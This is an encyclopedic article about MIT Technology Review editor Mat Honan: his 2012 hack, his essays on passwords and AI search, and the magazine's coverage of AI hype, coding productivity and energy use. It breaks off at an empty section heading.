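# Mat Honan and MIT Technology Review on artificial intelligence

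## Who Mat Honan is and what he is responsible for

Mat Honan is a technology journalist. Since August 2021 he has been editor in chief of *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine and website about new technologies owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He directs everything its newsroom produces, but he doesn't write every piece, and publishing one doesn't mean he personally endorses it. His record on artificial intelligence is mostly as an editor, because he has signed only a few pieces on the subject. His staff write most of the magazine's AI coverage, and outside authors contribute some.

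Much of the coverage concerns generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned in training data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one kind, the large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. These models sometimes produce false statements that read as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do or soon will do that go beyond the evidence, has been a constant theme of the magazine in recent years.

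Honan previously covered gadgets and the consumer internet. At the technology blog Gizmodo, he wrote about how Yahoo neglected the photo-sharing site Flickr after buying it. Because Flickr earned less than Yahoo Mail, it got fewer resources, which led to fewer users and even less revenue. Kottke.org's *posts about Mat Honan*, which quote his work over more than a decade, also record his disappointment that the iPhone 4S looked just like the previous model. He then moved to the magazine *Wired*.

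### The 2012 hack

On 3 August 2012, strangers took over and deleted Honan's Google account, posted racist and homophobic messages from his Twitter account, and remotely erased his iPhone, iPad and MacBook, all in the space of an hour. He described the attack within days in the *Wired* article *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012).

The attackers wanted his Twitter name, @mat, because it was short. One of them, a 19-year-old who called himself Phobia, got in touch afterwards and explained the method in return for Honan's promise not to press charges. Nobody had guessed or cracked a password. The attack ran like this:

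1. Honan's Twitter profile linked to his personal website, and the website gave his Gmail address.
2. Phobia typed that address into Google's account recovery page. Honan had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), so Google displayed his backup address with most of the letters masked. Enough remained to show that it was an Apple address, which meant that Honan had an Apple account.
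3. The public registration record for Honan's web domain contained his billing address.
4. Phobia's partner telephoned Amazon, posed as Honan and added a new credit card to his account. A caller needed only a name, an e-mail address and a billing address to do this, and the card number could be a fake.
5. In a second call the partner claimed to have lost access to the account, and offered the number of the newly added card as proof of identity. Amazon then accepted a new e-mail address for the account. A password reset sent to that address opened the page with the last four digits of Honan's real cards.
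6. At 4:33 p.m. Phobia called Apple's support line. He could not answer the security questions Honan had set up, but he had the billing address and the four digits, and Apple issued him a temporary password.

The attackers had Gmail's reset message sent to Honan's Apple mailbox, then used his Gmail account to get into his Twitter account. By 5:12 they were boasting there. They had wiped his devices only to stop him from getting back in.

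The four digits that Amazon considered harmless enough to display were the same four that Apple accepted as proof of identity. Neither company's staff could have seen the full vulnerability by studying only their own procedure. But Apple's rule was weak even without Amazon displaying the digits because, as Honan pointed out, anyone who takes a pizza order by phone hears the same address and card number.

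Apple told *Wired* that its staff had not completely followed its internal policies. Honan doubted this, since Apple's support staff had twice assured him that those details were all a caller needed. The evidence favours him. On the Monday after the attack, *Wired* used the technique to get into a different Apple account, and it reproduced the Amazon part twice within minutes. A single employee's lapse would not have been so easy to repeat. Apple also handled Honan's own call for help badly. Well into the 90-minute call, the representative addressed him as "Mr. Herman" and turned out to have been looking at the wrong account.

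Honan lost eight years of e-mail, documents he had stored nowhere else, and more than a year of photographs that covered his daughter's whole life. When he published the article, he did not know whether a data recovery service could recover the photographs, and he took up that question in a sequel about how he "resurrected" his digital life. He put much of the blame on himself because he had made no backups, had linked his accounts together, and had switched on Apple's Find My Mac service, which lets the owner erase a lost laptop remotely. Whoever orders the erasure also chooses the PIN that can reverse it, so the attackers had it.

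Apple and Amazon responded quickly after the story came out. Apple suspended password resets by phone for 24 hours, The Escapist reported in *Hackers Use Amazon to Crack Apple Users' Clouds*. On 8 August 2012, Silicon Republic reported in *Amazon and Apple make security changes following hack attack on Wired reporter* that both companies appeared to be taking steps to prevent a repeat. Tom's Hardware reported in *Apple, Amazon Close Holes that Allowed Honan Hack* that they had closed the security gaps.

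### Passwords and "Google Island"

Three months later, in a *Wired* cover story of November 2012, "Kill the Password", Honan argued that no password protects anyone any more, however long or strange it is. The Week's *Why it's time to kill the online password* summarises the argument. He objected that access to an account still depends on secrets, and "The Internet doesn't do secrets." The answers to security questions are publicly available. A mother's maiden name is on Ancestry.com and a school mascot is on Classmates, he observes in a passage reproduced in bram.us' *Kill the Password* (2012). The Dish's *The Age Of The Password Has Come To An End* (2012) quotes his proposal for systems that recognise people by what they do, where they go and what they carry, with every important account checking many such signals. Honan admitted that nobody yet knew what would replace the password.

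Security-minded readers disagreed with Honan. Muffett, in *Regrettably @Mat Honan is Entirely Wrong about "Killing Passwords"*, called password security an eminently solvable problem. He proposed stopping people from choosing guessable passwords, getting them to use password managers, and having companies store passwords in a scrambled form that thieves cannot easily reverse. The blogger Michael Tsai objected on different grounds, arguing in *Kill the Password* (2012) that the real fault was how easily a stranger can reset a password.

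Tsai had the better of it, at least on the evidence of Honan's own case. Muffett's measures would not have saved Honan, because the attackers never needed his password; Apple handed them a new one. Honan knew this. His August article had complained that passwords can be reset and "socially engineered" as well as cracked, and the November story included reset questions whose answers were on Google. But the headline claim was about passwords as such, and it was a forecast, where the August article had rested on a trick that *Wired* could repeat. People still log in with passwords fourteen years later. (The hacking story itself had a long afterlife: Honan returned to it when he wrote about ChatGPT.)

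Honan's best-known joke about the industry is "Google Island", a short satire he wrote in May 2013 after sitting through a four-hour keynote at Google I/O, the company's conference for software developers. The kottke.org post *Mat Honan visits Google Island* dates from the same month. In the satire, a self-driving boat carries Honan to an island where Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, greets him naked except for his glasses and explains that this shows a commitment to openness. Honan has accepted Google's terms of service by entering its waters, and the boat ride alone has given the company a right to data about him, down to the chemistry of his sweat. Page offers him a drink and, after Honan swallows it, mentions that it contains thousands of tiny sensors. He then tells Honan that his prostate is enlarged and recommends some music.

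Longform's *Welcome To Google Island* calls the piece a cautionary satire and highlights a passage in which Page has a "Google Being" that anticipates everything he would think, say or do, so exactly that the company has dispensed with his body.

On stage, Page had wondered aloud whether some small part of the world might be set aside for free experiment. Honan takes the idea literally and follows it to its conclusion. Everything on the island works, and Honan never doubts that Google can deliver. He is alarmed by how much a company would know and control once it had delivered, and by how little anyone would have knowingly agreed to. So the piece is not quite early scepticism about hype, which usually means doubting that a company can do what it promises.

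He was not hostile to technology companies in general, either. In the same year he wrote with delight about Vine, an app for six-second videos. He compared Instagram to an art museum and Vine to "a block party". He found Vine's culture loose and informal, and its users distinctly younger than society in general.

### BuzzFeed News and the new job

Honan left *Wired* for BuzzFeed News, where he became an executive editor and started the technology desk, the San Francisco bureau and a laboratory for technology, journalism and the arts. He mostly built and ran teams there. According to MIT Technology Review's biography of him, those teams won the Polk, Livingston and Mirror awards and a 2021 Pulitzer Prize. The prizes are sometimes mistakenly credited to Honan himself.

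MIT Technology Review (2021) announced his appointment on 19 July 2021, with a start date of 17 August and responsibility for the editorial direction of the website, podcasts, newsletters and print magazine. Honan said in the announcement that people badly wanted to understand how new technologies, science, the climate crisis and the pandemic were transforming society. He did not mention AI, and OpenAI would not release ChatGPT for another sixteen months. In his first editor's letter, later that year, he promised to "demystify" computing and to hold industries to account. A magazine that covers AI has to both explain and investigate, often in the same article.

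### Who owns the magazine and who pays for it

*MIT Technology Review* dates from 1899. MIT owns it outright through a nonprofit company, and senior MIT officers sit on the company's board, which oversees its finances and advises its chief executive. The company describes itself in its *Editorial guidelines* as editorially independent, with no duty to promote MIT or its employees. The one exception is MIT Alumni News, a section that the alumni association pays for.

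MIT Technology Review's money comes from subscriptions, advertising and conferences. MIT also subsidized it, at least until recently. In a 2019 statement about its funding, the magazine acknowledged "investment support" from MIT's general budget.

Some of the conferences sell businesses AI, or at least advice about it. The opening pages of the January/February 2026 issue, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), place advertising for this business next to the journalism. They begin with a two-page advertisement for EmTech AI, a conference for "enterprise leaders" at MIT in April 2026, with the slogan "Where AI Moves from Pilots to Performance". In the letter that follows, Honan warns that technology can be a factory for hype and says that the magazine tries to approach its subjects with "curious skepticism". An advertisement for a consulting firm's generative AI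 services comes after the letter. A second, broader event, EmTech Future, took place from 29 September to 1 October 2026, and MIT Technology Review (2026) billed it as the company's flagship.

None of this proves that advertisers shape the coverage, and the company has rules to prevent it. Under the guidelines, sales staff may not try to influence articles or hint that coverage is for sale. A sponsor that funds a package of stories may see design mock-ups but does not see the text before publication. Articles that sponsors supply must carry a label, and the newsroom takes no part in them. Under a separate MIT Technology Review policy, the publisher approves these articles, so Honan is not responsible for a sponsored article about AI that runs beside his reporters' work.

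The guidelines also allow some overlap between editorial and advertising interests. The company considers whether the broad topic of a special issue will attract advertisers. Editors, including the editor in chief, may meet potential advertisers to explain the magazine's mission, and the advertiser may pay for the trip. Commercial appeal can therefore influence which subjects get a special issue, and AI has a great many advertisers. The company's own account of its rules is not enough to establish whether commercial appeal has ever softened an article.

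### Who decides what appears

Honan sets the publication's direction and is responsible for all of it. Niall Firth, the executive editor for the newsroom, largely handles its day-to-day running. He oversees all the online journalism and manages the reporters, according to MIT Technology Review's *Niall Firth*. The guidelines reserve few specific decisions for the editor in chief. One is whether to accept a statement from an organisation that will not attribute it to a named person. Reporters are responsible for the accuracy of their own work, and an outside fact checker checks every feature and investigation.

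The senior editor for AI is Will Douglas Heaven, who has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and was previously chief technology editor at *New Scientist* (MIT Technology Review, *Will Douglas Heaven*). He also wrote three pieces for the January/February 2026 issue: an explainer on how AI generates video, a column against people who hype AI first and think later, and a long feature on researchers who study language models as if they were alien organisms. Honan wrote the issue's opening letter. The masthead listed two other journalists with AI in their job titles, James O'Donnell (AI and hardware) and Grace Huckins. An outsider can't tell from job titles who thought of a given story or who argued against it, though the byline shows who wrote it.

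One set of guidelines governs how all of them may use AI. It encourages journalists to try AI tools for transcribing interviews, searching documents or drafting headlines, but forbids them to draft articles with generative AI, in whole or in part. The rare exception is an openly disclosed demonstration in a story about the tools. The stated reason for caution is that these tools "often get things wrong", and the journalist remains responsible for whatever the magazine prints.

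Honan is still editor in chief. His name headed the masthead at the start of 2026, and he has a weekly newsletter for subscribers, "The Debrief", which shares its title with the editor's letter in print. He no longer writes every editor's letter. In October 2026, a new print editor who had joined that spring wrote it at his request, as *MIT Technology Review Introduces New Print Editor, Previews "Impossible Ideas" Issue* (2026) reports. She listed AI that encourages dangerous behaviour in its users as one of the ways technology has made life worse. Honan is responsible for the letter as editor in chief, but it expresses her opinion.

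## Honan's own view of generative AI

Honan gave his fullest account of generative AI in "AI means the end of internet search as we've known it", an essay the magazine published on 6 January 2025. He predicted that answers written by language models would make the list of links less prominent, mainly because people would prefer the answers. He expected this even though the answers are sometimes wrong and threaten the business he works in.

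### Answers instead of links

Google had been putting short answers above its links for years before it used generative AI to write them. The most familiar kind is the featured snippet, a sentence or two that Google copies from a web page and shows with a link to that page. In May 2023 the company began testing what it now calls AI Overviews. The software runs a search and passes text from several of the pages it finds to a language model, which writes a new passage. Google then adds links to the passage.

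Honan thinks this is a bigger change than it looks. If a snippet is wrong, the page it came from is usually wrong too, and the reader can see whose page it is. A model generates an AI Overview in response to the reader's search, and the result can contain a mistake that appears on none of the source pages, because the model has conflated two facts or presented a joke as fact. In May 2024 an AI Overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, which a Reddit user had once suggested as a joke.

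Honan thinks people will prefer these answers anyway, partly because keyword search is awkward and works best for someone who already knows the right words. With a language model, a person can describe the bird in the garden or the odd noise the car is making, and get an explanation drawn from sites that would have taken many searches to find. Honan calls this kind of search "addictive". He also thinks ordinary Google results have become cluttered and hard to navigate. He puts the attraction as a question that is hard to read as pure praise: "Who wants to have to learn when you can just know?"

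The blogger Doug Belshaw had much the same experience. His post *Who wants to have to speak the language of search engines*, which takes its title from another of Honan's questions, describes asking the AI search engine Perplexity for a browser extension that could take screenshots of a long web page, stitch them together and turn them into a scrolling animation. The extension also had to work on a site that required a login. No such tool existed, but Perplexity returned several ways of getting close, which a single keyword search would not have done.

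Honan is frank about the hazards of generative AI, including hallucination. In his example, Google's AI gave 2022 as the year *MIT Technology Review* went online, though its website dates back to the 1990s. As the magazine's editor in chief, Honan can spot the error at once, but someone unfamiliar with the magazine would have no reason to doubt the answer, and people mostly search for things they don't already know.

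Another is that the answers are not stable. A language model can word its reply differently each time, or get a different result for the same question, and a company can also tailor replies to what it knows about the person asking. Two people who look up the same thing may no longer read the same thing. Honan worries that this could be the end of "the canonical answer". (He may be a little generous to the past here, since Google was already varying its results by location and search history.)

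Lost traffic is the hazard that most directly affects Honan's own industry. Publishers let Google copy their pages because Google sends them readers. A zero-click search, which ends without a visit to any of the sites found, breaks that arrangement, and Honan reports that publishers are "completely freaked out". He had seen why in June 2024, when Perplexity's app sent him an alert about a drone company belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Honan recognised the story because *Forbes* had reported it behind a paywall, and Perplexity was now offering something very similar free. He texted a friend who had edited the original and asked whether *Forbes* had agreed to this, which it had not.

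In Honan's second test of a chatbot, ChatGPT described his *Wired* article about the 2012 hack but linked to another site's rewrite of it. In one respect this is worse than the misdated website, because a reader would find nothing wrong with the answer. The visit goes to the rewriter instead of the magazine that paid for the reporting. A licence doesn't necessarily prevent this, since Condé Nast, which owns *Wired*, had signed a deal with OpenAI the previous August.

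Honan acknowledges that he has an interest in the change. He writes that it matters beyond publishers and his own self-interest, and he discloses that *MIT Technology Review* had been in talks with AI companies. The magazine could lose readers to AI search but could also earn money from the companies that provide it. These interests could bias him in opposite directions, so they don't make his enthusiasm especially suspect, but readers should know about both.

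Honan sees search as a stage on the way to agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user instead of only answering questions. Software that can work out which part of a refrigerator has failed is close to being able to order the part. Less than three weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf.

### The executives

For the essay, Honan interviewed senior people at Google and OpenAI, the two companies with the most at stake. At Google, he spoke to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive; Liz Reid, who runs search; and Pandu Nayak, the chief scientist for search. At OpenAI, he spoke to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer.

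Pichai, whose company makes AI Overviews, described them to Honan as "one of the most positive changes we've done to search". Honan doesn't challenge this, largely because he agrees. His own doubts come from errors he saw while using AI products. Because the Perplexity alert, the wrong date and the misdirected link all happened to him, they are concrete and hard for a company to dismiss. But three anecdotes don't show how often such errors occur, which is what a reader deciding whether to trust the answers would most like to know.

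Belshaw had a different complaint, that the essay "weirdly focuses mainly on Google and OpenAI" and doesn't mention that Perplexity's users can choose which company's language model answers them. The omission hardly affects the forecast, since most people search with Google and publishers get their traffic from it. But the choice of models strengthens one of Honan's worries, because a shared answer becomes even less likely if users pick their own model as well as their own question.

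Honan discussed AI search again in February 2025, in an online session run by the magazine. Much of his running commentary since then is in his subscriber newsletter, so his freely available opinions on AI are limited to a handful of essays and letters.

### What has happened to search since

The best early measurement came from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Pew analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let researchers record it. They made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% produced an AI summary.

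People clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when there was a summary, compared with 15% when there was none. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. The study does have a narrower weakness, which is that Pew observed people's searches and did not assign summaries at random. Summaries appeared far more often for long queries and for questions, and people who ask factual questions may be less inclined to click anyway, so the kind of search could explain some of the gap. But that effect would have to be large to explain away a fall of nearly half. The 1% figure, which needs no comparison group, shows that very few people follow the links Google offers as the way back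 to its sources.

Later figures are consistent with this. Futurism, in an article on Google's redesigned search, cites a study that found users 58% less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appears. Communications of the ACM's *answer engines redefine search* reports that Semrush, a company that sells search-marketing tools, found Overviews on nearly 20% of Google queries in May 2025, up from 6% in January.

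Even so, four in five searches that spring had no AI summary, and links still worked. In *The Future of Search*, an essay for the *London Review of Books*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2025) observed that users have to scroll past advertisements and an AI Overview to reach the links, but that one of the links will quite likely lead to the right page even when the query is obscure, as he says many of his are. Honan was too quick to treat clutter as a sign that the old method was failing.

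Google opened AI Mode, a conversational version of search, to all American users in May 2025. A year later it introduced a new AI search bar that, according to On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, gives synthesised answers in place of links. Honan's title had sounded exaggerated in January 2025, but within seventeen months it was a fair description of what Google was offering.

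It is less clear that he was right about the reason. He expected people to move to AI answers because they preferred them, but Google put the answers at the top of a page that people were already using. Pew's data can't settle this, because a person who ends a session after reading a summary may be satisfied or may have given up. Chatbot use is better evidence, because people have to seek chatbots out, and it strongly supports Honan. An October 2026 article on the magazine's Japanese site, *米国で広がるAIへの反感、本当に嫌われているのは何か？* ("Antipathy to AI is spreading in the US: what do people really hate?"), gives Pew figures showing that half of American adults now use chatbots, more than twice the share in 2023. Some expert users had also come to like AI search. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a detailed blog about language models, found ChatGPT's search very good that September and, a day later,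 found Google's AI Mode "genuinely really good" and much faster.

#### Publishers' traffic

Honan's fears for publishers have largely come true, although it is hard to say how much of the damage AI Overviews caused. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat, which measures readership for news sites. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published the figures in January 2026.

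Pew's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much AI Overviews alone could have reduced clicks. Suppose that any search would lead to a click 15% of the time without a summary, and that a summary cuts this to 8%. With summaries on 18% of searches, the overall rate is 13.7%, a fall of about 8%. For a fall of a third, summaries would have had to appear on roughly 70% of searches, so there were probably other causes too. Some people had switched from Google to chatbots. The comparison also starts in November 2024, when the American presidential election raised news traffic.

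Prashanth Chandrasekar, who runs Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, blames AI in general. He told The Economist that AI is "basically choking off traffic to most content sites", a remark quoted in The Week's *Is AI killing the internet?*. Stack Overflow is an extreme case, because programmers started using chatbots early and can now get from them the answers that the site's users used to write.

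Google disputes the general picture. Reid wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from search to websites were roughly stable year over year, but she published no data to check this against. She also wrote that users were going more to forums, videos and posts with first-hand perspectives. If so, both sides could be right, because Google's total could hold steady while newspapers lost a large share of it. In a 2026 interview for *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search*, Reid again said that Google was working to send people to sites with "firsthand perspectives". Her interviewer, a journalist, wrote that he eagerly awaited the traffic.

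#### Errors

Both faults that Honan found by hand also appeared in systematic tests in 2025. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. They report in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) that the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Some tools linked to copied or syndicated versions instead of the original, as ChatGPT had done with Honan's article, and a publisher's licensing deal did not guarantee a correct citation.

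The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a broader test later that year. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

Neither test measured AI Overviews, and both concern news, where facts change quickly and the model's training data is out of date. They also covered products from the first half of 2025, several model generations ago. Reid says errors and fabrications have become less common since, but concedes that the technology is "certainly not perfect by any stretch". She is probably right about the trend, but fewer errors don't entirely remove Honan's worry, because people check less when a source is usually correct. Willison recommends a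 routine for checking claims that includes tracing each one to its original context. Anybody who did this with ChatGPT's account of the hack would have ended up at *Wired*, but Pew's 1% figure suggests that very few people do.

### Art, scepticism and malaise

Honan takes a firmer position on art. In a 2025 editor's letter on creativity, he treated generative AI as a tool and wrote that art made with it still depends on a person who steers it, though he added, "I could be wrong."

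This seems slightly at odds with the search essay, where he was content for a machine to compose the whole answer. He probably thinks people want different things from an answer and from art. Someone with a broken refrigerator wants to know what is wrong with it and doesn't care who explains, while someone looking at a painting usually cares whether a person meant it. His position leaves unclear how much steering is enough, since typing a single sentence into an image generator is a kind of steering. The US Copyright Office considered a legal version of this question in January 2025 and concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to count as the author. Honan is stricter in his own newsroom, where the ban on drafting articles with generative AI applies however carefully a journalist steers it.

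Honan's phrase "curious skepticism" still describes his outlook best. It comes from his January/February 2026 letter, "Miracles and wonders, and wondering about miracles", which opens with the investor Peter Thiel's 2011 complaint that the world had been promised flying cars and got 140 characters. Honan thinks the following decade was even more trivial. It produced grocery delivery, "burrito taxis" and an app called Yo, while the most celebrated startup that seemed to be doing real science was Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. He understands why people became cynical and suggests that perhaps no company should be as powerful as the technology giants.

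He then counters the complaint, writing in MIT Technology Review that while everyone was watching the apps, other people were making quiet progress on gene editing, mRNA vaccines, nuclear fusion and flying cars. He considers this progress as real as the hype. He ends by partly agreeing with the "tech bros", who he thinks are wrong about a lot but right that people can solve large problems.

The letter mentions AI only as "intelligent machines", in a list between quantum computing and carbon capture. "Curious skepticism" therefore describes Honan's attitude to technology as a whole, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a verdict on chatbots. It does fit the way he wrote about search, where he tried the products, liked them and reported what they got wrong. It is less useful as a principle, because almost any technology journalist would agree with it and an editor couldn't use it to decide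 how much to doubt a particular claim.

By April 2026 Honan was describing a different mood, which he called "AI malaise", in an essay that accompanied the magazine's list of ten things that matter in AI. Amy Nordrum, one of his executive editors, explained the term in TechTarget's *Q&A* (2026), an interview at the EmTech AI conference. She said people feel both overwhelmed and underwhelmed by AI, and in some ways frustrated. She distinguished this from resistance, which was on the magazine's list and which she applied to the minority who protest. She described the malaise as far more widespread and said those who feel it are mostly "just checking out". Nordrum thought it might be a passing stage, in which people fall somewhat out of love with a technology before they find better ways to use it.

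The Pew figures on the magazine's Japanese site fit the first half of that description, that people are weary of AI, better than the second, that they have checked out. More American adults now expect AI to harm society than to benefit it, and 71% would oppose an AI data centre in their area, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power station. Yet chatbot use has more than doubled since 2023.

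## The magazine's case against AI hype

Honan's staff have had to work out case by case what "curious skepticism" means in practice. Their three best-known attempts are the AI Hype Index, a chart that offers only the editors' judgement; "Hype Correction", a package of articles assessing other people's evidence; and "Power Hungry", an investigation of AI's energy use that produced numbers outsiders could check.

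### The AI Hype Index

The index began in late 2024. That December, MIT Technology Review's *The AI Hype Index* (2024) reviewed a year in which more than 70 countries had voted. It reported few serious deepfake campaigns but plenty of "AI slop", such as pictures of a muscular Donald Trump. The index was still running in July 2026. AInauten's *The AI Hype Index* describes an edition that featured two dexterous household robots from the company 1X alongside an open letter in which economists warned of job losses.

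The chart has two axes, one from hype to reality and the other from doom to utopia. To place an item, the editors must judge both how far to believe it and whether it is good news. People often confuse these questions, assuming that anyone who worries about AI must also believe everything its makers promise. In the January/February 2026 edition, the editors noted that social media was full of videos of women being strangled, made with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. Those videos exist and are horrible. The editors also mentioned AIdol, a much-promoted Russian humanoid robot that fell on its face at its debut, a failure that mostly affected its makers.

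MIT Technology Review accurately calls the chart its "highly subjective take". The axes have no numbers, and the page gives no rule for placing items, so two editors could disagree about an item with no way to settle it. The items also change from one edition to the next, so nobody can use the chart to tell whether hype is rising or falling. Some entries are the magazine's own opinions. In one, the magazine says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, has all the hallmarks of a conspiracy theory. Heaven had made that argument in the magazine a few months earlier.

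The Hype Index has a confusingly similar name to Stanford HAI's annual AI Index Report, which compiles measurements. The Hype Index is closer to an editorial cartoon, and quickly shows what the magazine's editors think is silly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges a different problem, which is that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data.

### "Hype Correction"

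In December 2025 the magazine argued in a package of articles that people should lower their expectations of AI. In Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*, the magazine says it wanted to show what generative AI could and couldn't do. The package was a finalist at the awards for AI reporting by a medium-sized newsroom.

In the opening essay, Heaven (2025) called 2025 a year of reckoning and made four points. Large language models aren't the whole of AI, and they won't lead to AGI. Businesses shouldn't expect AI to fix their problems quickly. There may be an investment bubble, but bubbles differ in what they leave behind. ChatGPT was neither the beginning nor the end of AI. The points about businesses and ChatGPT are hard to argue with. The claim about AGI was a forecast, and Heaven stated it with more confidence than the evidence allowed. Systems built on language models improved enormously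 during 2026, and researchers still disagree about whether they lead to AGI.

O'Donnell, also on the staff, wrote about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, through Altman's own statements, and argued that they had often set the terms on which everyone else discussed what AI might do. Altman was an obvious choice, since he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already started and that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." But grand language doesn't make a forecast wrong. The same essay predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and such systems did arrive that year, most visibly in mathematics.

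Alex Heath, a freelance journalist with unusually good access to technology executives, wrote the article on the bubble. He explained what people mean by an AI bubble and what might happen if there is one. Even some technology executives thought a bubble was possible. Altman had told reporters that August that investors were overexcited, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said something similar the next month. However, a bubble concerns prices, and investors can pay far too much for a technology that works.

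#### Does AI make programmers faster?

Edd Gent, another freelancer, interviewed more than 30 developers, executives, analysts and researchers about AI coding tools and found the evidence mixed. Early studies by GitHub, Google and Microsoft found that developers finished tasks 20% to 55% faster, but all three companies sell such tools. The consultancy Bain called the savings in practice "unremarkable". GitClear, which analyses developers' output, found that engineers were producing about 10% more durable code (code that isn't deleted or rewritten within weeks) than in 2022, but that several measures of quality had declined sharply.

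Gent cited a July 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers worked on real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. AI made the programmers 19% slower, though they thought it had made them 20% faster.

Mike Judge, a developer who had guessed that AI made him 25% faster, tried a version of this on himself. For six weeks he estimated how long each task would take, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work. AI slowed him down by a median of 21%. He then looked for the increase in new apps, websites, games and coding projects that a real jump in productivity should cause, and found that the numbers had stayed flat.

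Both results looked different within months. METR ran a larger study with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers who had taken part in the first one now needed about 18% less time with AI. The uncertainty was wide, from 38% less time to 9% more, and newly recruited developers saved only about 4%. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In April 2026 TechCrunch reported that releases of new mobile apps, which had been flat, were up about 60% on a year earlier, according to the research firm Appfigures.

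Gent cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of all code within six months of March 2025. Amodei was wrong about the date, but coding has moved in the direction he predicted. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and coding agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

Still, Gent's article was careful. He reported on the tools that existed, allowed that AI coding might be both the best and the worst of times, and warned that constant new releases made the question harder to answer. But some of the weaknesses he described were specific to particular models, such as their tendency, as Judge put it, to do eleven things out of a dozen and forget the last. The article's concern about maintenance has held up better, because the release of many new apps doesn't show whether anyone will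 be able to fix them in five years.

#### Lawyers' jobs and the Tarbell fellowship

Michelle Kim argued that chatbots able to pass the bar exam would not replace lawyers soon and might never do so. Exam questions are already neatly defined, whereas lawyers have to work with clients' missing facts and conflicting aims. In PRBench, a test of professional reasoning that Scale AI released in November 2025, the best model earned only 37% of the available points on the hardest legal problems.

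The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the "not yet". In March, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They did find tentative signs that employers in those occupations were hiring fewer young people. That matters for law because junior staff do much of the document review and first drafting, and a firm can shrink for years by hiring less without dismissing anybody. The study covers many occupations, so it can't establish what is happening in law firms. Models have also improved considerably since March, which makes "maybe not ever" much less likely to prove right.

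Kim wrote the article as a Tarbell fellow. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career journalists to work in newsrooms, and its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute, both of which also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. It's hard to see the funders' influence in this article, because people who fear AI tend to think it will become extremely capable, while Kim argued that it was less capable than its makers suggested.

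### "Power Hungry"

Casey Crownhart and James O'Donnell worked for six months on the energy investigation, which appeared in May 2025. Their main story was the centrepiece of a series, "Power Hungry: AI and our energy future". The Online Journalism Awards' *Power Hungry* page lists the project as a finalist for technology reporting. The only part of the work that can be credited to Honan personally is a live online event about the findings, which the page says he hosted with the two reporters. Nearly 1,000 subscribers registered for it.

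Crownhart and O'Donnell concentrated on inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. Earlier researchers had focused more on training. A company trains a model once but runs it for every request. The reporters cited estimates that inference accounted for 80% to 90% of AI's computing power.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all declined to give useful numbers on the energy used for inference, as Willison noted when the story came out. So the reporters turned to open models, which anybody can download and run on their own equipment. Researchers ran these models and measured how much energy the graphics chips used for each request. For text and images, the reporters then doubled the result to allow for cooling and the other computing in a data centre.

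| Request | Model | Energy (joules) | Energy (watt-hours) | Time in an 800-watt microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reply, small model | Llama 3.1 8B | 114 | 0.03 | 0.1 seconds |
| Text reply, large model | Llama 3.1 405B | 6,706 | 1.9 | 8 seconds |
| Standard image | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2,282 | 0.6 | 3 seconds |
| Higher-quality image | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 4,402 | 1.2 | 5.5 seconds |
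| Five-second video, 8 frames per second | CogVideoX, older version | 109,000 | 30 | 2 minutes |
| Five-second video, 16 frames per second | CogVideoX, newer version | 3.4 million | 944 | 71 minutes |

A reply from the large text model uses 6,706 joules. An 800-watt microwave uses 800 joules per second, so the same amount of energy would run it for about 8.4 seconds.

The large text model used more energy than the image generator, which many people would not expect. Generating video with the newer video model used more than 500 times as much energy as a reply from the large text model.

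#### Masley's objection

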